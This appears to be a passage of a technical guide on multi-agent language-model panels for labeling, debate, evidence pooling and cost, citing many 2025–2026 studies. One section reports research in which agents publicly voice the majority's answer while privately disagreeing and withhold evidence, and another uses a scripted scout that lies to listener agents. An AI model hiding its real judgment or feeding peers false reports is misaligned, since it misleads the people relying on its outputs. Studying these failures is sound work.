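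Their main results don't include a single coder working alone or the average gain from discussion, so it's unclear whether one coder with the new rules would have done as well as two. The average F1 of 0.68 is also hard to interpret, because they balanced the data before scoring. If a code was present in half of the items and F1 was calculated for "present", a coder that always answered "present" would score 0.67.

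### Independent annotators and a verifier

An annotator-verifier system replaces the discussion with a decision by one more agent. In the version Ke and colleagues tested, three annotators label an item independently and give their reasons, then a verifier compares the reasons and chooses the final label, so each item takes four calls. All four agents ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1 for text and a Qwen3 model for images. The table shows average accuracy over the seven datasets, where a label counts as correct if at least two of the five human annotators chose it.

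| Prompts | Single agent (%) | Annotators and verifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 64.1 | 65.4 |
| Similar labeled examples added | 67.6 | 68.3 |
| Tuned with SPO, an existing method | 69.8 | 70.2 |
| Tuned with ANT-OR, the new method | – | 74.7 |

With comparable prompts, the panel scored only 0.5 to 1.3 points higher than a single agent and needed four times as many calls. A single agent with a tuned prompt beat the panel with untuned prompts by more than four points.

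ANT-OR made a larger difference. It uses 200 labeled items to find the agents' mistakes, pairs each mistake with similar items that the agents labeled correctly, and has a model describe how they differ. The resulting rules and examples go into the agents' prompts. Human teams revise a codebook in much the same way after a trial round. Without the rules, average accuracy on the four text datasets fell from 71.8% to 68.1%.

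The full ANT-OR system beat every single-agent method on all seven datasets. Its average lead over the best single-agent method for each dataset, chosen by test score, was 2.5 points. This is one of the stronger results for a panel, although one dataset involves extracting medical terms rather than choosing a label. However, Ke and colleagues didn't test ANT-OR with a single agent, so the gain may come mostly from better instructions.

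### Eight models reviewing research papers

Scientific peer review follows a similar procedure. Reviewers judge a paper independently, respond to its authors, discuss it with one another, and leave the decision to a senior reviewer called an area chair. Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, reproduced these stages with up to eight models from different families. They used 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences and compared the models' judgments with those of the original reviewers.

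A single model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did. Eight models together were only as good as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as humans'. The models' combined reviews also missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised.

Discussion did not correct the shared errors. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that after the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models, instructions against conformity, and pointing out the weaknesses the models had missed. None of them both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

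The area chair's decision depended on whose reviews it received. In a separate test with nine models as area chairs, all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human reviews, according to Newsroom America. The comparison favors the human reviews because the conference had used them to make its decision. It still shows that an additional judge can't be relied on to correct errors that a panel's members share.

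Models that disagree with human reviewers are not always wrong, though. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that, on every measure they could construct, AI reviews were better than reviews by well-paid experts, even though journal editors and authors had judged the human reviews to be unusually good. This doesn't contradict the finding that the models share errors, because a review can be useful without its score being accurate. But it does make human scores a less certain standard for deciding whether the models or the humans are wrong.

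### What accuracy means when trained people disagree

Suppose five trained annotators label the Millbrook comment, and three choose "not offensive" while two choose "offensive". If the majority sets the gold label, a panel that answers "offensive" is wrong. Under the rule that Ke and colleagues use, both labels are right because each has at least two supporters. A third approach treats the panel as another annotator and measures how well it agrees with the other five. The same systems can rank differently under each rule.

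The choice matters because disagreement often remains after careful training. Ke and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. Even with the revised guidelines, kappa ranged from 0.39 for privacy labels on medical texts to 0.84 for types of billing. On the privacy task, every system scored between 88% and 94% accuracy, partly because the scoring rule accepts both labels whenever the annotators split three to two. Accuracy on that task is therefore of little use for judging which system best follows the guidelines.

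Ke and colleagues report 88.9% accuracy for people, 14 points above ANT-OR, but some of that gap may come from the scoring. A human label counts as correct if at least one of the other four annotators chose it, while a model's label must match at least two of the five annotators. If each person independently chose "offensive" with probability 0.8, a human annotator would score about 92% under the first rule, while a model that behaved exactly like another person would score about 85% under the second.

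*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that scoring against pooled human labels often makes model judges appear to match or surpass people when the people disagree. In the same example, two people agree with each other 68% of the time, while a model that behaves like one of them agrees with the majority of a large group 80% of the time. The model would seem to outperform people only because the group's majority varies less than one person's label.

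A fairer test is to set aside one human annotator and score both that person and the panel against the remaining annotators, using the same rule. The agents' first labels are also worth keeping, because a unanimous final label for the Millbrook comment does not show that the agents initially read it in different ways, as the human annotators did.

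## When each agent holds different facts

In most of the systems described so far, every agent reads the same item, so the panel can gain only from differences in how the agents interpret it. A designer can also split the evidence among agents. One might see a post, another the account's history, and a third the results of an image search. Agents that communicate can then learn facts missing from their own prompts, which a vote on their first labels can't supply.

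### A hidden profile with two labels

Social psychologists study this problem with a task called the hidden profile, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985. Everyone in a group knows a few shared facts, which favor a wrong option. Each member also knows something that nobody else does, and the group would favor the right option if it combined these private facts. But the members don't know which of their facts are private.

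Suppose three agents must label an email as "phishing" or "legitimate". The facts below are invented.

| Fact | Who has it | Label it favors |
|---|---|---|
| The sender's name matches a regular supplier | all three | legitimate |
| The invoice is for the usual amount | all three | legitimate |
| The sender's web domain is two days old | agent 1 | phishing |
| The bank account differs from the one on file | agent 2 | phishing |
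| The supplier already sent this month's invoice | agent 3 | phishing |

Assume that both labels are equally likely at first, that each fact multiplies the odds of its label by 3, and that the facts are independent given the true label. Each agent has two facts for "legitimate" and one for "phishing", so its odds are 3 × 3 / 3, or 3 to 1, for "legitimate". All three choose that label with 75% confidence. Together, the five facts give odds of 27 to 9, or 3 to 1, for "phishing".

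The first vote is therefore unanimous and wrong. Adding the agents' log-odds makes the error worse, because it counts the two shared facts three times and gives 96% confidence in the wrong label. A router can't help either, since no agent starts with the right label. A debate that stops as soon as all agents agree would end before anyone mentioned the bank account.

For discussion to succeed here, the agents must state their private facts even though they already seem to agree, and then weigh all five facts instead of counting how many agents favor each label.

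### HiddenBench

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested whether groups of language models can combine facts held by different agents. Its benchmark, HiddenBench, first appeared in 2025 and now has 65 tasks, most with four agents and three options. In one task, four agents choose a safe place to go. They all know that West City has supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The remaining two each hold half of the evidence that the tunnel to East Town is blocked. North Hill is the right choice, but no agent can work that out alone.

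Across 15 models, agents averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% after discussion and about 98% with all the facts. Models that did better alone didn't reliably do better in a group.

People find these tasks hard too. On three of them, human accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% afterward, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts.

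The low starting scores are deliberate. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those on which GPT-4.1 agents usually failed when the facts were split between them and usually succeeded when given all the facts. HiddenBench therefore measures what happens when shared facts mislead a group, but not how often that happens in ordinary work.

### Facts that nobody mentions

To find out where the discussions failed, Li and colleagues changed the procedure on 18 of the tasks.

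| Procedure (accuracy, %) | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| An extra agent summarizes each round | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Structured exchange, then a decision | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| Every agent first states all its facts | 92.6 | 98.2 |

In the structured exchange, each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarizes the best evidence and votes. The last row shows that these models can use the facts once someone states them, so the main problem is that they don't state them. Simply telling agents to share everything was less effective. GPT-4.1 agents given that instruction reached only 46.7% in a separate test on three tasks.

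*Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with three models on HiddenBench, including the recent DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. After free discussion, the groups' majority votes were right 24% to 32% of the time, although the same models scored 62% to 90% when given every fact. With the DeepSeek model, a text search found private facts stated in full in only 1.7% of cases. The search would miss paraphrases, but the transcripts clearly contained little useful evidence. With each model, a separate decision call did worse after reading the full discussion than with no notes.

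Private facts aren't always the useful ones, however. Imel and colleagues also wrote 60 scenarios in which they could change which agents held the useful facts and which held the misleading ones. They then gave a decision model a shortened set of notes that favored the facts the fewest agents held. Accuracy was 90% to 97% when the useful facts were private and the misleading ones shared, but 18% to 40% when this was reversed. On average, favoring the least-shared facts did no better than picking facts at random.

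The decision model also gave extra weight to facts that carried the names of several agents. Removing the names raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points when the shared facts were misleading, but lowered one model's accuracy by about 11 points when the facts were useful. In the phishing example, a judge should count the supplier's name as one fact even if three agents repeat it, because repeating it is not an independent check.

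### How a correct minority can win

Agents often conform to a majority even when they all see the same item, and with split evidence this can hide the facts that the group needs. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, describe the process with three rates:

- c is the chance that an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
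- a is the chance that an agent that does this also adopts the majority's answer privately.
- γ is the net rate at which visible disagreement moves agents toward the right answer.

When almost every agent is wrong, the share of agents with the right answer changes each round by a factor of

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The correct minority grows if this factor is above 1, which happens when c is below γ / (γ + a). If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the threshold is about 0.55, so the group can recover even if agents hide almost 55% of their disagreements. If a rises to 0.9, the threshold falls to 0.40.

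Mansuri and colleagues estimated the rates for nine models by asking each agent for its answer in public and again in a separate private query. Discussion helped less as c rose relative to the threshold, both on HiddenBench and on medical diagnoses where the clues were split between agents. The pattern was unclear on questions that require several linked facts.

The formula accounts only for whether answers are right, and it underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong majority. Those recoveries happened when agents shared hidden clues, so what agents say when they disagree matters, as well as whether they disagree. Models that reason at length tended to share evidence for their own answer and leave out evidence for the correct one. GPT-4o-mini used evidence less well, but its groups more often shared enough to settle the question, and it gained more from discussion.

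### Ignoring an informed peer and trusting an unreliable one

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a hidden-profile experiment from August 2026 in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. Each model took part in 400 episodes. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 reached a correct majority about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other Claude models. One agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time. Four agents voting at random would reach a correct majority in 31% of episodes, because many votes would tie. Some of the groups did worse than that because the facts they shared were misleading.

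Another experiment tested the opposite error. A listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout sometimes lied, but the listener had no warning that any source might be unreliable. The reports partly overlapped, so the listener could identify the liar from contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

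Anthropic points out that making agents generally more or less trusting of one another would reduce one error and increase the other. A more trusting agent listens to the lone peer with the decisive fact, but it also believes the liar. The two can look the same to the listener because each contradicts the rest of the group. Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, however, so better judgment may reduce both errors.

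In the scout experiment, the listener could also check a claim against overlapping reports, but in a hidden profile nobody else in the group can confirm a private fact. Agent 2 in the phishing example should therefore pass on the two account numbers or the record itself, so that another agent can check them, rather than just say that the account looks wrong.

### One prompt with all the evidence

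For classification, if all the evidence fits in one prompt, the baseline to beat is one agent that reads all of it. A vote among agents with partial evidence is too weak a baseline, because a discussion could beat it by a wide margin and still recover only part of the accuracy lost by splitting the evidence.

This baseline also has a theoretical justification. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* proves that the best possible decision based on all the evidence is at least as accurate as the best one based on messages about it. An agent with all the evidence could write the same messages itself and apply the same decision rule. But the proof assumes the best possible use of a prompt, and real models can overlook or misuse facts in a long one.

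Splitting the data can hurt performance even when agents know about the split. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided the input for 30 computing tasks, such as sorting numbers, between agents that could message each other freely. With GPT-OSS-120B, the success rate of two agents was 15% to 49% lower than that of one agent with all the data. The agents shared plenty of information but often failed to combine it correctly.

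*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against the single prompt. Before each turn, its controller chooses who speaks and whether to challenge the leading answer, clarify a disagreement, ask for new evidence or bring in a quiet agent. When simple rules made these choices, groups averaged 83% on HiddenBench across 12 models. Groups that spoke in a fixed order averaged 26%, and agents that had all the facts but voted without discussion averaged 70%.

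The largest gains over that full-information vote came from small models. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 26.7% to 64.4%, while Qwen2.5-32B scored about 91% either way. This fits the exception in the theory, since small models probably make poor use of a long list of facts. The comparison favors the steered groups, because the controller can try several messages before choosing one, while the agents with all the facts got no similar extra computation. The scores also suggest that the steered groups answered 45 tasks while the others answered all 65, which makes small differences hard to interpret. A better test would give one agent all the facts and as many calls as the group used.

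### When the evidence can't be pooled

Sometimes one agent can't have all the facts. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, list limits on memory, context length and bandwidth, and observations in a form that another agent can't read. *PACE* (2026) also lists tasks that need several external tools at once or separate, isolated environments for running code. Privacy can also prevent agents from sharing their data. In these cases, the designer has to decide what the agents should send one another.

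Agents can sometimes share probabilities instead of their private facts. In the phishing example, the shared facts alone give odds of 9 to 1 for "legitimate". Each agent reports 3 to 1, so its private fact must have divided the odds by 3. Dividing the shared odds by 3 once for each of the three agents gives 9/27, or 3 to 1 for "phishing", the right answer. Chu and Shen (*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, 2026) used this correction on a task with three independent sensor readings, and it recovered the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings with both Qwen models they tested.

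The correction fails when facts matter only in combination. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If each type is equally likely, both agents correctly report a 50% chance of a match whatever they see, so combining their probabilities can't help determine whether the connectors match. On a task of this kind, Chu and Shen got 44 of 60 answers right by combining probabilities and all 60 by forwarding the facts.

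The probabilities must also be accurate. In a maze task where two agents saw different parts of the map, Shi and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities were often no more useful than their preferred moves alone. Correcting the probabilities for past errors consistently improved the decisions.

If an agent holds too much information to send, another agent can ask for the part it needs. Chu and Shen gave one agent an error code and another a manual of repair decisions, and limited messages to 64 tokens. When the agent with the code asked for the relevant entry, all 100 answers were correct, compared with 74 out of 100 when the agent with the manual sent as many entries as would fit. A more compact format removed this advantage for manuals of up to 64 entries.

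*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports a related experiment on privacy, in which 138 groups of three people worked on a hidden-profile hiring task. A language model that guided the discussion without seeing the candidates' ratings raised the rate of correct consensus from 32.6% to 56.5%. So a facilitator doesn't need the private data to help, but the participants could still share it with one another, and the experiment doesn't cover cases where they can't.

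None of these experiments tests text classification under real privacy or length limits, so any lesson for moderation is an inference. If separate tools search an account's history and the surrounding thread, they should probably return facts to one agent that chooses the label, rather than each choosing a label. For the Millbrook comment, the account search might show that the writer lives in Millbrook, which would make the remark look more like a self-deprecating joke. If privacy rules forbid sharing that detail, a calibrated probability from the agent that can see it may be the best substitute, but it could lose information if the detail matters only in combination with something in the thread.

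## What pooling costs and when to call more models

A panel can improve the labels and still cost more than the improvement is worth, because on many items the extra calls don't change the label.

### Calls, tokens and delay

Three agents that vote make three calls per item, or nine if they also revise their answers twice. In stance detection, COLA needed 7 times as many calls as a direct prompt, and MPRF needed at least 12 times as many. Even with the same number of calls, a debate uses more tokens than a vote.

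Suppose the instructions and a comment take 300 tokens, and each response takes 200. The table compares nine independent answers with the nine-call debate.

| Nine calls on one comment | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | 2,700 | 1,800 |
| Debate, reading only the latest responses | 6,300 | 1,800 |
| Debate, reading the whole transcript | 8,100 | 1,800 |

If every agent reads every response, doubling the number of agents quadruples the total response text they read in each round. In Huang and Caragea's ten-call test on product attributes, debate and voting therefore used the same number of calls but different numbers of tokens.

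Debate also takes longer. If each call takes four seconds, nine independent calls can run at once and finish in four seconds, while the debate takes twelve.

Whether the extra tokens improve accuracy depends on the task. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, going from one agent to seven raised accuracy on MMLU from 90.8% to 92.6% and generated 5.7 times as many tokens. On the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, the same change generated 4.5 times as many tokens and lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 75.4%.

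### Debate systems against simpler methods

*Multi-LLM-Agents Debate* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, ICLR 2025) compared five debate systems with three single-model methods on nine benchmarks. The table averages results over the five benchmarks that are mainly multiple-choice. The other four test mathematics and programming.

| Method (average accuracy, %) | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
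| Direct prompt | 71.0 | 51.7 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 77.3 | 60.6 |
| Self-consistency | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Du and colleagues' debate | 74.7 | 56.0 |
| Multi-Persona | 71.2 | 48.5 |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 72.1 | 53.2 |
| ChatEval | 76.9 | 63.3 |
| AgentVerse | 75.9 | 25.0 |

With both models, self-consistency beat every debate system on four of these five benchmarks. ChatEval's tie when using Llama comes entirely from the fifth, a set of admission and licensing exams. Outside these five, two debate systems using GPT-4o-mini beat self-consistency on competition mathematics by up to two points.

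Some of the low scores have specific causes. AgentVerse requires a strict answer format that Llama often failed to follow, and Multi-Persona instructs one agent to contradict whatever the other says. *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate* also kept each system's original prompts. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised GPT-4o-mini from 65.3% to 80.7% on MMLU, so weaker prompts may explain part of the debate systems' deficit. The comparison therefore tests the published systems better than it tests debate among well-prompted agents.

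*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison on seven text datasets and six with images. The table shows average accuracy on the text datasets. Ordinary debate has three agents and two rounds, while adversarial debate forces one agent to oppose another.

| Model | Direct prompt (%) | Vote of five samples (%) | Ordinary debate (%) | Adversarial debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
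| Llama 3.1-8B | 51.0 | 52.6 | 53.9 | 38.2 |
| InternLM3-8B | 60.3 | 61.5 | 61.3 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.3 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.2 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 60.1 |

Ordinary debate beat the direct prompt by 2.0 points on average, while the vote beat it by 1.4. Li and colleagues report that debate used far more tokens than the single-agent methods and took considerably longer. On images, debate had a larger lead over the vote, about four points, but it beat the direct prompt by only about two. The vote used step-by-step reasoning, which hurt badly on some image questions.

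Li and colleagues examined 100 failed debates and found that agents had reinforced one another's mistakes in 65 of them. In another 17, an agent gave the right answer but the final step missed it.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for multi-agent methods at equal compute. It compares methods using Llama 3.1-70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, at up to about 20 times the estimated running time of one step-by-step answer. That single answer scored 64.3%, while the best settings reached 68.7% for self-consistency, 70.0% for debate and 71.4% for mixture-of-agents. In a mixture-of-agents, several calls propose answers and later layers of calls combine them, so the text that each call reads doesn't grow with every layer.

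Debate's lead of 1.3 points over self-consistency is small for 1,000 questions, especially since each score is the best of several settings on those same questions. The mixture's lead of 2.7 points is more convincing. Extra computation helped mostly on harder questions. Using 15 to 20 times as much as a single answer requires raised accuracy by 2.2 points on easy questions, 8.5 on medium ones and 9.0 on hard ones. Wunderlich and colleagues measured difficulty by asking each question 20 times, which takes too much computation to be a practical way of deciding which questions need more. Checking whether a few initial answers disagree takes less.

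### Debating only the splits

Suppose a team has 10,000 comments, three agents and two rounds of revision. Debating every comment takes 10,000 × 9 = 90,000 calls. If the team collects three independent labels and debates only the 25% of comments on which they differ, it needs

10,000 × 3 + 2,500 × 6 = 45,000 calls

Debating only when models disagree can also keep them from revising correct answers. In Elahi and colleagues' tests, this gave better labels on four of five tasks than debating every item.

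The other 7,500 comments get no review. If their labels are right 90.9% of the time, as unanimous labels were in Kohli's MNLI test, about 680 will be wrong. Debate probably wouldn't fix many of these errors, because no agent starts with the right label.

Requiring more agreement doesn't solve the problem either. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), models predicted the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. Sixteen votes from one model carried as much information as 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes. Accepting a prediction only when two different models' panels were both unanimous gave a kappa of just 0.39 and left 79% of the tests without a prediction.

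Catching unanimous errors requires evidence from outside the panel. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a system that estimates when judges are likely to miss the same false claim and sends those cases to be checked against evidence. A moderation team could have a person label a random sample of the comments on which all the models agreed. If the models were wrong on 27 of 300, their error rate on such comments would probably be between 6% and 13%.

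### A learned trigger for debate

A trigger can also work from a single agent's answer. In *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2025), one agent answers, argues against its own answer, and states its confidence in both positions. A small neural network then uses 41 features of the text, such as hedging words and sentence structure, to decide whether to start a debate. Fan and colleagues trained the network on two datasets and tested it on six others with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

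| Dataset | One step-by-step answer (%) | Vote of five (%) | Debate on every question (%) | iMAD (%) | Tokens per question, full debate | Tokens per question, iMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 76.6 | 77.3 | 81.9 | 82.0 | 4,034 | 1,300 |
| MMLU | 86.8 | 88.2 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 3,348 | 1,010 |
| GSM8K | 71.3 | 74.5 | 76.4 | 84.8 | 3,446 | 1,025 |
| Images and general knowledge (OKVQA) | 88.3 | 89.2 | 89.8 | 90.3 | 7,803 | 2,601 |
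| Everyday images (VQA-v2) | 77.5 | 77.6 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 8,796 | 3,489 |
| School science (ScienceQA) | 86.0 | 86.2 | 89.4 | 90.8 | 6,777 | 2,893 |

iMAD started a debate on 4% to 22% of questions. It used 57% to 70% fewer tokens than debating all of them, but 1.3 to 2 times as many as a single answer. The headline saving of 92% is relative to GroupDebate, a much more expensive system, and the headline gain of 13.5 points is relative to a single answer on GSM8K.

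The GSM8K result is hard to interpret. Gemini scored only 71.3% on these grade-school mathematics problems, while GPT-4o-mini scored 93.6% in the ICLR comparison. Fan and colleagues limited outputs to 512 tokens, so some errors may have been unfinished answers, which a classifier could easily detect. On the other five datasets, iMAD averaged 0.4 points higher than full debate and 3.7 points higher than a single answer.

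The trigger still misses many useful debates. On MMLU, it let debate correct 3.4% of the questions but skipped another 3.5% that debate would have corrected. A simpler trigger, based only on the agent's stated confidence, used slightly fewer tokens but was less accurate on every dataset. Its threshold came from earlier work, though, and tuning it to these questions might have improved the results.

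### When to stop a debate

In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model act as judges and debate questions such as which of two responses is better, for up to ten rounds. After each round, their stopping rule counts how many judges are right on each item and fits a curve to those counts. It ends the debate when the curve has barely changed for two rounds in a row.

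Across 22 combinations of model and dataset, the rule stopped after about five rounds on average, with accuracy at most 1.03 points below that of the full ten rounds. But ten rounds seems to be more than needed. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rule used four to eight rounds and beat a fixed three-round debate by only 0.03 to 0.61 points, well within the margin of error. The ten-round debate beat a plain seven-judge vote by just 0.3 points on average. It led on all six datasets with Gemini but trailed by 7.8 points on one of them with Llama.

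Counting correct judges also requires gold labels, so a team can use the rule to choose a number of rounds on labeled items, but not to decide when to stop on a new comment. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) proposes a rule that doesn't need labels, in which a judge model scores how closely the agents agree after each round. This rule is meant to save computation and doesn't itself improve the answers.

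### Sending disagreements to a person

When the models split on a comment, a team can send it to a person instead of running a debate. At 30 seconds each, the 2,500 splits in the example would take about 21 hours to review. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) uses a narrower rule to check AI-written clinical notes. Two of its three judge calls use models from one family, and a second check runs when the judge from the other family disagrees with both. The judges disagreed on at least one question in 57 of 277 cases.

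A split doesn't necessarily mean that the panel is failing. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often ideal panels disagree. Their K agents are independent, and each is right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p. A panel is visibly split if at least two agents choose each label, which has probability

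1 − p^(K − 1) × (Kq + p) − q^(K − 1) × (Kp + q)

The subtracted terms are the chances that at most one agent is wrong and that at most one is right. If 20 agents are each right 90% of the time, the panel splits on 61% of items, but its majority is right more than 99.999% of the time.

Three agents can't split this way, but they can disagree two to one. If they are independent and each right 90% of the time, they disagree on 27% of items, close to the 25% in the moderation example. The majority is right on 90% of those items, so a person who reviewed them all would change only one label in ten.

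The size of the majority still matters. With 14 agents that are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% when the vote is 8–6. A team with limited reviewing time should therefore start with the closest votes. Sasahara and colleagues add that a minority warning of a serious risk should stay visible, which would apply to a single vote for "phishing".

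Too little disagreement can be a worse sign than too much, because it can mean that the agents make the same errors. Suppose three agents assign binary labels to 100 comments, and each gets 10 wrong, but they disagree on only 10 comments. At most two agents can be wrong on each split comment, so those comments account for at most 20 of the 30 total errors. At least 10 errors must then be on comments that all three got wrong, which make up at least 3.3% of the total. If the errors were independent, the expected figure would be 0.1%.

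### Testing a panel before using it

A team can find out whether a panel is worth its cost by testing it on labeled comments:

1. Divide the comments at random into a development set and a test set. The people who set the gold labels should not see the panel's answers.
2. Use the development set to choose the prompts, models, weights, debate trigger and number of rounds.
3. On the test set, run the plain prompt, the best prompt and the best member. Also sample the best member repeatedly until it has used as many tokens as the panel.
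4. Save the panel's first answers and score their vote. If the agents debate, also have them answer again without seeing one another's responses.
5. Record calls, tokens, delay and unreadable answers for every method.

The comparison should be paired, because every method labels the same comments. Suppose the panel gets 15 more of 1,000 comments right than the best baseline. It might have corrected 40 of the baseline's errors and made 25 new ones, or corrected 20 and made 5. McNemar's test uses only these corrections and new errors. If the two methods were equally accurate, a correction and a new error would be equally likely. A difference at least this large would then occur about 8% of the time in the first case and 0.4% in the second, so only the second is strong evidence for the panel.

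*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses an exact version of this test and applies Holm's correction, which sets a stricter standard when there are many comparisons. It excludes items where either model's answer was unreadable. A team choosing a system should count those as errors, since an unreadable answer gives it no label.

Each comment should count once in the analysis, no matter how many agents voted on it. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons between systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

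To choose the number of agents, the team can score panels of increasing size on the development set, but the results are often too noisy to show a clear best size. Hu and colleagues recommend seven agents, but on one dataset their small Gemma model scored 70.9% with five, 71.1% with seven and 71.6% with eleven, with margins of error of almost three points. The smallest panel that scores about as well as the best one is usually the better choice.

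The team should stop adding agents when paying a person to find and correct the same errors would cost less. If debating all 10,000 comments raised accuracy by one point over the three-agent vote, it would take 60,000 extra calls to gain 100 correct labels, or 600 calls per label. If debating only the comments on which the agents split gave the same gain, it would take 150 calls per label. A fourth voter that added 0.2 points would take 500 calls per additional correct label.
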